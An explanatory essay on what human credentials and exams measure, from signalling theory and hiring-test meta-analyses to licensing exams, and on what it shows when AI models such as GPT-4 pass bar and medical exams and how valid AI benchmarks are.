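People can deliberately change the cases a program faces. Russell and Norvig's chapter mentions a program that had graded essays for a business-school entrance exam since 1999 and agreed with human graders 97% of the time, about as often as two human graders agreed with each other. If such a program relied on features like length and rare words, it could do very well on essays that candidates wrote for human readers. Once candidates found out, they could write long, ornate nonsense, and the 97% agreement rate would no longer hold.

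Finding out how a system works can take a long time. Mitchell describes a 2007 study that seemed to show that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill over one that pushes it down. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only when it was helped, and found that babies preferred whichever scene had the bouncing. The original team disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a repeat of the study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an investigation that took this long would end after people had stopped using the model.

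A buyer with little time can do what Pfungst did and change the conditions without knowing the mechanism. A firm that wants a model to read invoices could try it on invoices with reordered columns, another currency or a total that doesn't add up. If the model handles these, its method has mattered less than the sceptics feared, at least for invoices. For changes that nobody has thought to test, the firm still has to rely on some idea of how the model works, much as an airline relies on the lift formula for weather its pilots haven't flown in.

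## What human credentials measure

Employers have a similar problem with people. A hospital can't watch every candidate operate for ten years before it hires a surgeon, so it asks for a credential, meaning a degree, licence or certificate that others accept as evidence of competence. Meyer argues in *The Credential was always a Workaround* that employers came to rely on credentials because judging ability directly cost too much. He studied chemical engineering in the 1980s and couldn't connect the equations with any real process until he spent a semester and a summer working for Nestlé, partly on molten chocolate. The placement was optional, so a classmate could have earned the same degree without making that connection.

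### Building skill or revealing it

Economists have two main explanations for why people with degrees earn more. The human capital account, which Gary Becker and others developed in the 1960s, is that schooling makes people better at their work. The signalling account is that a degree reveals ability the student already had. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, since the employer pays before finding out what the worker can do. It showed that a degree could improve the employer's odds of choosing an able worker even if students learnt nothing useful.

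Suppose that half of all workers produce 1 unit of value and half produce 2. The employer can't tell them apart, but believes that graduates produce 2 and everyone else produces 1, and pays them accordingly. The degree is easier for the more productive workers, so it costs them half as much:

| | Less productive worker | More productive worker |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without a degree | 1 | 1 |
| Pay with a degree | 2 | 2 |
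| Cost of the degree | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Pay with a degree, minus its cost | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The less productive workers do better without the degree (1 against 0.5), and the more productive ones do better with it (1.25 against 1). Only the more productive workers enrol, so the employer's belief is correct.

The degree is informative only because the combined time, effort and fees needed to earn it differ between the two groups. If that total were 0.75 for everyone, the less productive workers would also gain by enrolling, and the employer would soon discover that graduates were no more productive than anyone else.

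Signalling can also be wasteful. Without degrees, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, which is more than either group keeps in the table. The standard is also partly arbitrary. Any degree that costs the less productive group between 1 and 2 would separate the groups equally well, and a harder one would only take graduates more effort. Spence showed that employers could even settle on different standards for men and women of equal ability. If the cost to a less productive worker was 1.1 for the men's standard and 1.9 for the women's, a productive man would keep 1.45 and an equally productive woman 1.05. Neither employers nor workers would have any reason to change their behaviour.

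To keep his example simple, Spence assumed that teaching had no value, but he accepted that real education can also build skill. The economists Kevin Lang and David Kropp looked for signalling in real data, and LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009) discusses their work alongside Spence's. When a state makes children stay at school until 16, the human capital account predicts a change only among those who would have left earlier. The signalling account also predicts that some who would have left at 16 will stay until 17, to distinguish themselves from the new 16-year-old leavers. Lang and Kropp found that American attendance laws raised enrolment among older students whom the laws didn't require to attend. This supports signalling, but it doesn't show that schools teach nothing. Patients rely on the skills surgeons learn in medical school, as well as the ability they show by getting through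 it.

### McClelland's case for testing the work itself

In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973), the psychologist David McClelland argued that intelligence tests predict school grades because schoolwork consists of similar tests, and that neither test scores nor grades predict much else. He compared eight straight-A students from a late-1940s class at Wesleyan University with eight who had barely passed. By the early 1960s both groups included lawyers, doctors, research scientists and teachers, and he couldn't tell the groups apart by their occupations, though sixteen people are too few to prove much. He also cited a study of scientific researchers in which the most successful third had a college grade average of 2.73 and the least successful third 2.69, both roughly a B-minus.

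McClelland suspected that where test scores did predict success, social class was often the reason. He used figures from a typical American town on which children later went to college:

| | Higher-status family | Lower-status family |
|---|---|---|
| High IQ | 71% | 23% |
| Low IQ | 18% | 5% |

McClelland emphasised that high-scoring children from lower-status families were hardly more likely to go to college than low-scoring children from higher-status ones (23% against 18%). But in both kinds of family, high-scoring children were about four times as likely to go as low-scoring ones. Class clearly mattered, but it can't explain the difference between high and low scorers of the same class.

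McClelland's alternative was "criterion sampling", or testing people on a sample of the work itself. To find out whether people can drive, for example, an examiner should give them a driving test. At the time, applicants to the police in Massachusetts took a three-hour intelligence test that included words like "quell" and "pyromaniac". McClelland would have had testers follow police officers around, list what they did, and test applicants on a selection of it. Practising word analogies may only make people better at word analogies, but practising for a driving test makes them better drivers, so examiners using criterion sampling could tell candidates exactly how to prepare.

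McClelland recognised difficulties with this approach. A job can involve a huge number of small skills. One project listed more than 50 for an apprentice woodworker, but had found no simple way to measure whether a petrol station attendant was pleasant to customers. Tests also show what people can do when asked, while many jobs depend on what they do without being asked. McClelland's analogy was that how much beer people can drink is a poor guide to how much they do drink.

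*A reconsideration of testing for competence rather than for intelligence* (Barrett and Depinet, 1991) reviewed the research on McClelland's main claims and found only limited support for them. By then, psychologists had much more evidence from hiring.

### What hiring studies found

In a typical hiring study, researchers test applicants or employees, collect supervisors' ratings of their work, and correlate these with the test scores. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of this research. Using data on more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, they estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, and 0.23 for unskilled jobs.

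Work samples, which test applicants on part of the job, did slightly better at 0.54, but they cost more and suit only applicants who already know the job. The figure for years of education was only 0.10. People who apply for the same job usually have similar amounts of schooling, which leaves little difference for a study to detect, so the low figure doesn't mean degrees are worthless.

Correlations are easier to understand as odds. If test scores and job performance both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job is

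1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. With a correlation of zero the chance is 50%, the same as a coin toss. At 0.51 it is 67%. At 0.31, the figure that later researchers proposed, it is 60%, so 40 of every 100 people who scored in the top half would do below-average work.

Even a correlation of 0.31 can be worth a lot to a large employer. Schmidt and Hunter estimated that a worker one standard deviation above average produces extra output worth at least 40% of the job's average salary, or $16,000 a year on a salary of $40,000. If a firm hires the top-scoring half of its applicants, their test scores will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. The average gain over hiring at random is the correlation times 0.8 times $16,000, or about $6,500 per worker each year at a correlation of 0.51 and $4,000 at 0.31. A test can therefore pay for itself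 across hundreds of workers even if it is a poor way to judge any one of them.

### The dispute over the corrections

The studies behind the figure of 0.51 found an average correlation of 0.28. Hunter, who did the original analysis, made two corrections. One was for unreliable ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. He assumed such pairs of ratings correlate at 0.60, and divided 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 to get 0.36.

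The other correction was for "range restriction". If a firm hires only people with high scores, its employees' scores will be close together, and the test will seem less useful than it was for choosing among all the applicants. Hunter raised his estimate by another 42% to allow for this, which brought it to 0.51.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that this second correction was far too large. Researchers had usually tested employees whom firms had already hired by other methods, so their scores should vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Hunter's correction would be right only if the original hiring methods had correlated with the test at 0.80 or more, but the highest such correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find were about 0.50.

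Without the second correction, Hunter's estimate returns to 0.36. Sackett and colleagues then included jobs at every level of complexity and added later American and European data, which lowered the estimate to 0.31. They acknowledged that they had made the same mistake in their own research and taught it to their students. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, recall that one reviewer asked why they hadn't published this 40 years earlier.

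Their estimates for other hiring methods fell too. The last column converts each new correlation into the chance that someone in the top half on the method is in the top half on the job:

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Chance of above-median work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
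| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers by a common standard. An unstructured interview is closer to an ordinary conversation, and it correlates less than half as strongly with performance.

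The estimate for work samples fell because Sackett and colleagues used a newer review of 54 studies, which had found a weaker relationship with job performance. There was no correction for range restriction to remove from Schmidt and Hunter's figure.

These results partly support McClelland. Sackett and colleagues point out that the best methods tend to be tailored to a particular job. But the work sample, which is closest to what he proposed, did barely better than the general ability test he wanted to replace. The correlations also vary a lot between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation for structured interviews would be below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. Firms can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47 across every combination of five common methods, not far below the 0.51 from the older estimates.

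Newer data suggest an even lower figure for ability tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century (40,740 people) and reports a corrected correlation of 0.22. At that correlation, someone who scores in the top half on the test has a 57% chance of doing above-median work.

Defenders of ability tests dispute the lower figures. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues that employers have long valued mental ability, so they may have selected for it even when they didn't use the test being studied. That is plausible, especially where a firm required a degree. However, Sackett and colleagues had calculated that if firms had hired only the top 5% of applicants by a method that correlated at 0.50 with the test, their estimate would rise only from 0.31 to 0.34. The paper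 also objects that Sackett and colleagues did not control for the complexity of the job. This objection is stronger, because Schmidt and Hunter's figures varied so much between unskilled and professional work that one average for all jobs is of little use to an employer hiring for either.

The choice of outcome may matter more than the corrections. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army project in which mental ability correlated at only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. Someone in the top half on the ability test would have a 55% chance of an above-median rating and a 73% chance of above-median proficiency. The Army measured proficiency with hands-on tasks and written tests of job knowledge, so McClelland could have replied that one test was again predicting another. But a soldier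 who can dress a wound properly has a useful skill, even if his supervisor rates him poorly. Ratings also reflect things that a proficiency test misses, such as everyday effort.

Psychologists still disagree about how much employers should rely on ability tests. In a review publicised by the University of Surrey (2024), Stephen Woods and Fiona Patterson urged employers to give the tests less weight in graduate and professional hiring, and perhaps eventually to drop them. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argued that employers should keep using them.

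### Exams that license doctors and lawyers

Unlike a hiring test, a licensing exam is meant to keep out people who would do the job badly, not to find the best candidate. This makes the exam hard to study, because people who fail don't practise and nobody can observe how they would have done. Researchers have performance data only for people who passed, a problem called range restriction.

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took a Canadian licensing exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. The exam is close to a work sample, because doctors examine and talk to actors who play patients. By 2005, 17.1% of the doctors had received at least one complaint that regulators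 upheld for action or kept on file after investigating. Doctors whose communication scores were two standard deviations lower had a 38% higher complaint rate. The score therefore predicted something that matters to patients, although most doctors with low scores received no such complaint.

Written exams can also predict results for patients. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) examined 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks or heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all trained outside the United States and taken the same American licensing exam. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, an extra 20 points on the exam, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 4% lower risk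 of death. If 5% of patients would otherwise have died, that means two fewer deaths per thousand, which is a small effect for any one patient but important across a health system. The study can't show that the knowledge in the exam caused the difference, because doctors with high scores may also be more careful.

The evidence for the American bar exam, which most lawyers must pass before they can practise, is weaker. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2023) compared recently admitted Nevada lawyers' exam results with ratings of their effectiveness by supervisors, peers and judges. Neither the multiple-choice nor the essay scores had much relationship with the ratings. But all of the lawyers had qualified, and ratings are unreliable, as the hiring studies found. The result is good evidence that a high pass means little more than a narrow one, but much weaker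 evidence about whether the exam keeps out people who would harm their clients.

### What a credential takes for granted

A credential certifies that a person met a standard on a sample of tasks by a certain date, often after a required course of study. Employers and clients infer much more from it, and they are often justified in doing so because they already know a lot about people in general.

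The bar exam doesn't test common sense, such as whether a candidate would go to the right courthouse or notice that a client was too upset to follow the advice. Examiners can leave such things out because nearly every adult who can pass the exam can also do them. People's mental abilities also tend to be correlated, as the general factor reflects, so a good answer about contracts is some evidence that the candidate could learn an unfamiliar area of law.

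Persistence is another unstated part of the credential. Most American lawyers spend three years at law school before they take the bar exam, where they have to meet deadlines and keep working at subjects they dislike. In Spence's terms, the degree is a better signal of persistence if persistent people find it easier to finish than others do. A candidate who passed the exam after one weekend of study would have the same score, but an employer would know far less about how that person would handle a two-year case.

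Before doctors work alone, they also complete a residency, where senior doctors watch them treat real patients, correct their mistakes and can stop anyone who is unsafe. The Canadian and Pennsylvania studies therefore followed people who had both passed an exam and trained in this way. The studies don't show how well the same scores would predict the work of someone without that training.

A licence also makes its holder accountable. Patients can complain to a regulator that can end a doctor's career, and clients can sue a lawyer for negligence. This gives professionals a reason to be careful with work their exams never covered, and to turn down work they can't do. An American law licence generally allows a tax lawyer to defend someone accused of murder. Few tax lawyers would take the case, because they know how little the bar exam prepared them for it and how badly a serious mistake could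 hurt them and the client.

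## What it shows when an AI passes a human exam

An AI model that passes the bar exam hasn't spent three years at law school and has no licence to lose. People have still drawn much the same conclusion from its score as they would from a person's:

1. A person who passes the bar exam or a medical licensing exam is probably competent.
2. This system passed.
3. So this system is probably competent.

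The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is only about people. The argument also needs the premise that a pass is about as good evidence of competence in a machine as in a person. The research that supports licensing exams doesn't establish this, since all the candidates in it were human.

Roschelle's *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams* explains how deeply exams depend on people. Test makers try out each question on a sample of human candidates and keep the questions that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. They then check whether people's scores agree with other measures of their performance. Neither step guarantees anything about a candidate who answers in a different way. Roschelle once met a housepainter who had learnt physics from encyclopedias. The man talked about it well, but his knowledge was wide and shallow, and nobody would have taken him for a physicist.

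How strongly a pass indicates competence depends on how many incompetent candidates also pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people sit an exam and half are fit to practise. If 90 of the fit candidates and 30 of the unfit ones pass, someone who passes has a 75% chance of being fit. Now suppose that 200 AI systems sit the exam and half are fit for the job. 98 of the fit systems pass, but so do 90 of the unfit ones, because they are good at exam questions and bad at things the exam leaves out. A system that passes has only a 52% chance of being fit, up from 50% before the exam. A fail would still be informative, since only 2 of the 12 systems that failed would be fit.

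### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states share, is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written answers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273. Human candidates get twelve hours for the exam, while GPT-4 took six minutes, according to *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024).

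Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the 90th percentile came from. OpenAI's technical report gave no source, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The likeliest source was an unofficial chart based on the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. GPT-4's rank fell as Martínez changed the comparison group:

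| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The bottom row is calculated from the one above it. Martínez estimated that of every 100 first-time candidates, 62 score below GPT-4 and 31 fall short of 270, the most common pass mark. Of the 69 who pass, 31 (45%) therefore score below GPT-4. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but these figures put GPT-4 at the 45th. The estimates for first-time candidates are approximate because they assume that scores follow a bell curve. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion.

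All these percentiles describe the same score, so the dispute is about how impressive the pass was. The score on the written half is less reliable. The original researchers marked GPT-4's answers without the official marking guide, comparing them with successful answers from Maryland whose scores had not been published. They had no reported training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. They gave the written half 140 points. But GPT-4 had 158 points from the multiple-choice half, a result Martínez replicated, so it needed only 115 more to pass in Arizona. About 95% of first-time candidates score higher than 115 on the written half, and GPT-4 would have passed even if the marking had been very generous.

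The wording of the instructions also affected GPT-4's score. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when Martínez just asked it to answer them, and 79.5% when he gave it detailed instructions and worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th percentile and roughly the 82nd. Examiners give all human candidates the same instructions, which is one reason their scores can be compared.

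### What lawyers are paid for

Soon after GPT-4's launch, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that its bar exam result revealed very little about legal work, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They also suspected that its training data included test questions. GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it remembered the old answers. This objection is weaker for the bar exam, because the test dated from July 2022 and GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

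Human lawyers aren't paid to answer exam questions either, yet clients reasonably rely on their passes, so the point about lawyers' work doesn't by itself explain why a model's pass should mean less. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the bar exam overemphasises subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and underemphasises practical skills. A person who has learnt that much law has usually shown ability and persistence, whereas a model picks up legal knowledge as a by-product of training on enormous amounts of text. In Spence's terms, six minutes of computing is a poor signal, because it is about as easy for an unsuitable model as for a suitable one.

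The suggestion that models rely on shallow reasoning has held up less well. It was a fair reading of the evidence in 2023, but in 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which require long, original proofs. Those results don't show whether a model would notice that a client is hiding something.

### Medical advice from models that pass

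Hardly anyone in medicine still seriously doubts the second premise. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) states that language models get near-perfect scores on licensing exams, and that the best reasoning models rival or exceed doctors on demanding diagnostic tasks. It adds that in one such comparison, the model outscored doctors overall but wasn't significantly better at listing the dangerous conditions that doctors must not miss. Someone had also prepared the case before the model saw it, whereas real patients arrive with a jumble of symptoms and don't know which ones matter.

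In the Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public have to supply the facts. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

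The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups could each chat with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 answers.

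Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. At those odds, if a third of the people using a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

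The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions, about a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking the right ones.

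The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually beat the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. AI-simulated patients didn't predict the results much better. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their success in a given scenario had no relationship to real people's.

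This is strong evidence that we can't infer from an exam score that a model will help the public. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked medical ability, since people withheld facts from them and overlooked correct suggestions. But a doctor's job includes drawing facts out of patients and making sure they understand the answer. The Canadian licensing exam tests these skills, and its communication scores predicted later complaints. The Oxford models had in effect passed the written half of a doctor's qualification, then did badly at something closer to the practical half.

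### Newer models and real patients

The Oxford participants weren't ill. The researchers collected their answers between August and October 2024, so the models tested are now very old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would do any better. Later studies have tested parts of the problem, but none described here repeats the Oxford comparison with current models.

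*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE on real patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history and suggested possible diagnoses, doing the questioning that had gone wrong at Oxford. Human supervisors watched in real time and never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and patients and clinicians responded well. The results show a system designed for the task can interview patients under supervision, much as a new doctor does during residency. The study didn't establish whether AMIE could work alone or whether it did better than a doctor would have, and it recommends larger comparative trials.

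Professionals may be better placed than the public to use a model's answers, but they can also trust it too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions used a model without being told that its answers or citations were wrong on some questions. The physicians became more accurate with its help but sometimes relied on it when they shouldn't have. The model was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample, so a physician who always agreed with it would be wrong on about one in seven of them.

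Exam-style testing can also make a model look worse than it is. Researchers had reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test forced the model to choose A, B, C or D and stopped it from asking questions, which isn't how people use a chatbot. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, using both the exam format and messages written the way patients write. If the format changes the result, neither a pass nor a fail in the exam format is enough to judge the model's advice.

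### Whether success carries over

An exam can cover only a small part of a profession. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and this general factor helps examiners infer how a candidate will handle the rest. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in machines by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found an average correlation of 0.73 between scores on 12 tests across 591 models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and attributed 75% of the variation to one factor.

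Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) got a different answer in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using 29 models and 27 tasks. Three factors fitted their data best, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. A set of questions from the law school admission test was only weakly related to the reasoning factor and hardly at all to the other two, so general ability was a poor guide to performance on that exam. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and the right set for machines may be different.

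The high correlations between models' scores also have a cause that doesn't apply to people's scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is often a proxy for model size. Large models beat small ones at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate if the sample includes both. Model age has a similar effect. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between rankings on different benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading skill among schoolchildren of mixed ages because both increase with age.

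Even a perfect correlation between models wouldn't show that improving one model at one task improves it at another, which is called transfer. Suppose that three models get these scores out of 100:

| Model | Bar exam questions | Interviewing clients |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 40 |
| Medium | 75 | 55 |
| Large | 90 | 70 |

The models' scores on the bar exam and at interviewing clients correlate perfectly. The developer of the medium model now trains it on thousands of old bar questions, and its exam score rises from 75 to 90. Someone who trusted the correlation would expect it to score 70 at interviewing, like the large model. If the training doesn't improve its interviewing, it still scores 55. The correlation also doesn't show whether 70 is good enough, since it would be just as high if every interviewing score were 30 points lower.

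Human candidates can cram for an exam but not for every exam at once, whereas AI companies have the money to try to prepare their models for all of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improve together only because developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the deep world, passing a bar exam would be far better evidence of how well a model can do other legal work.

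Epoch's data slightly favor the contingent explanation. One general component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much smaller one separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. These were mostly Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the gains had not fully carried over to mathematics. Burnell and colleagues had similarly found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so the training may have improved one ability at the expense of another.

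Neither finding rules out transfer. Epoch points out that the early language models learnt only to predict text, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. The best test of transfer would be an unusual task that developers hadn't trained for, but outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise a model has acquired. An employer who wants help only with familiar work may not mind which it is, but the difference matters when a new law or disease appears.

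### Why exams are still useful

Exams are a quick and easy way to test AI models. A company can give a new model the multiple-choice half of the bar exam on the day the model is finished, then give the same questions to every rival model. The Oxford study, by contrast, needed more than a thousand people and almost two months of data collection, and its models were out of date by the time it was published.

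Human exams are also familiar, and their scores are easy to compare. A lawyer who has never heard of an AI benchmark knows roughly what the bar exam covers and how hard it is. Martínez's figures put GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd. OpenAI's choice of comparison group was misleading, but the exam still showed a huge improvement from one model to the next.

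Exams are most useful for ruling out certain kinds of incompetence. A model that often gets basic questions about contracts wrong shouldn't advise anyone on a contract without supervision, however well it writes. Testers should first check that the format didn't cause the errors by running both versions, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues in effect recommend. The best models now score near the maximum on medical exams, so the scores no longer show which of them knows more, but the exams can still identify a cheap or badly adapted model that doesn't know enough.

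No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* argues that a score matters only for the inferences people can draw from it. People could infer from GPT-4's pass that it knew a good deal of general American law and could apply it to short, tidy problems. To infer more, researchers would have to compare the exam scores of many systems with how well each one does the job, as psychologists did for people.

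## Whether benchmark scores predict useful work

Psychologists could estimate how well ability tests predict job performance because they had test scores and supervisors' ratings for tens of thousands of employees. Researchers have no comparable data for AI models, which are few and soon out of date, so they have relied on audits of benchmarks, trials on paid projects, experiments with programmers and national statistics. Models have improved quickly on most of the tests, but a model's performance on one test is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

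### How well benchmarks are made

Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford study of medical advice, also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

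One of the review's examples of a poor sample is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles harder ones. The review covers papers only up to 2024, and a test may be good even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. But 47% of the papers gave none, so anyone who relied on their tests had to trust that they measured what their names suggested.

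Researchers can check whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure by comparing how models rank on them. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models should rank in a similar order on both, and in a less similar order on a benchmark of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of reasoning and of knowledge failed the check, because a model's rank on a reasoning test matched its rank on knowledge tests about as closely as on other reasoning tests.

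A test's format often mattered more than its subject. In a statistical model that included both, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Tests in which an AI model graded free-form answers mostly formed a group of their own, whatever they were supposed to measure. A ranking based on multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide for an employer who wants written reports, even if the questions are about the right subject.

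Wrong answers on BBQ, a common test of social bias, may reflect poor reasoning rather than prejudice. In one item, the model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model that reasons badly might answer "John" even if it isn't prejudiced. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests.

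Some of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge probably reflects differences in model size. The largest open model that Desai and colleagues tested had more than a thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. They acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. If a single general ability drives most scores, a benchmark can predict useful work reasonably well even if its name misdescribes what it tests.

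Tests of agents, AI systems that take many steps with software tools, have further problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an examination of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. On one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time, so a model that scored 50% would have beaten it by only 12 points. An agent can pass this way when the right response is to refuse a customer's request, because doing nothing also leaves the booking unchanged.

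Many of these benchmarks also use an AI model to play the customer. Caban reports that changing the simulated customer moved agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 did not report how much graders agreed beyond chance. He chose the papers to illustrate kinds of failure, so that share may not hold for the whole field.

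Few studies compare intelligence-style tests directly with practical tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) plots models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests against their standing on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. People often preferred the model with the lower ARC score. These votes are limited evidence about useful work, because a voter may prefer an answer for its tone and never use it.

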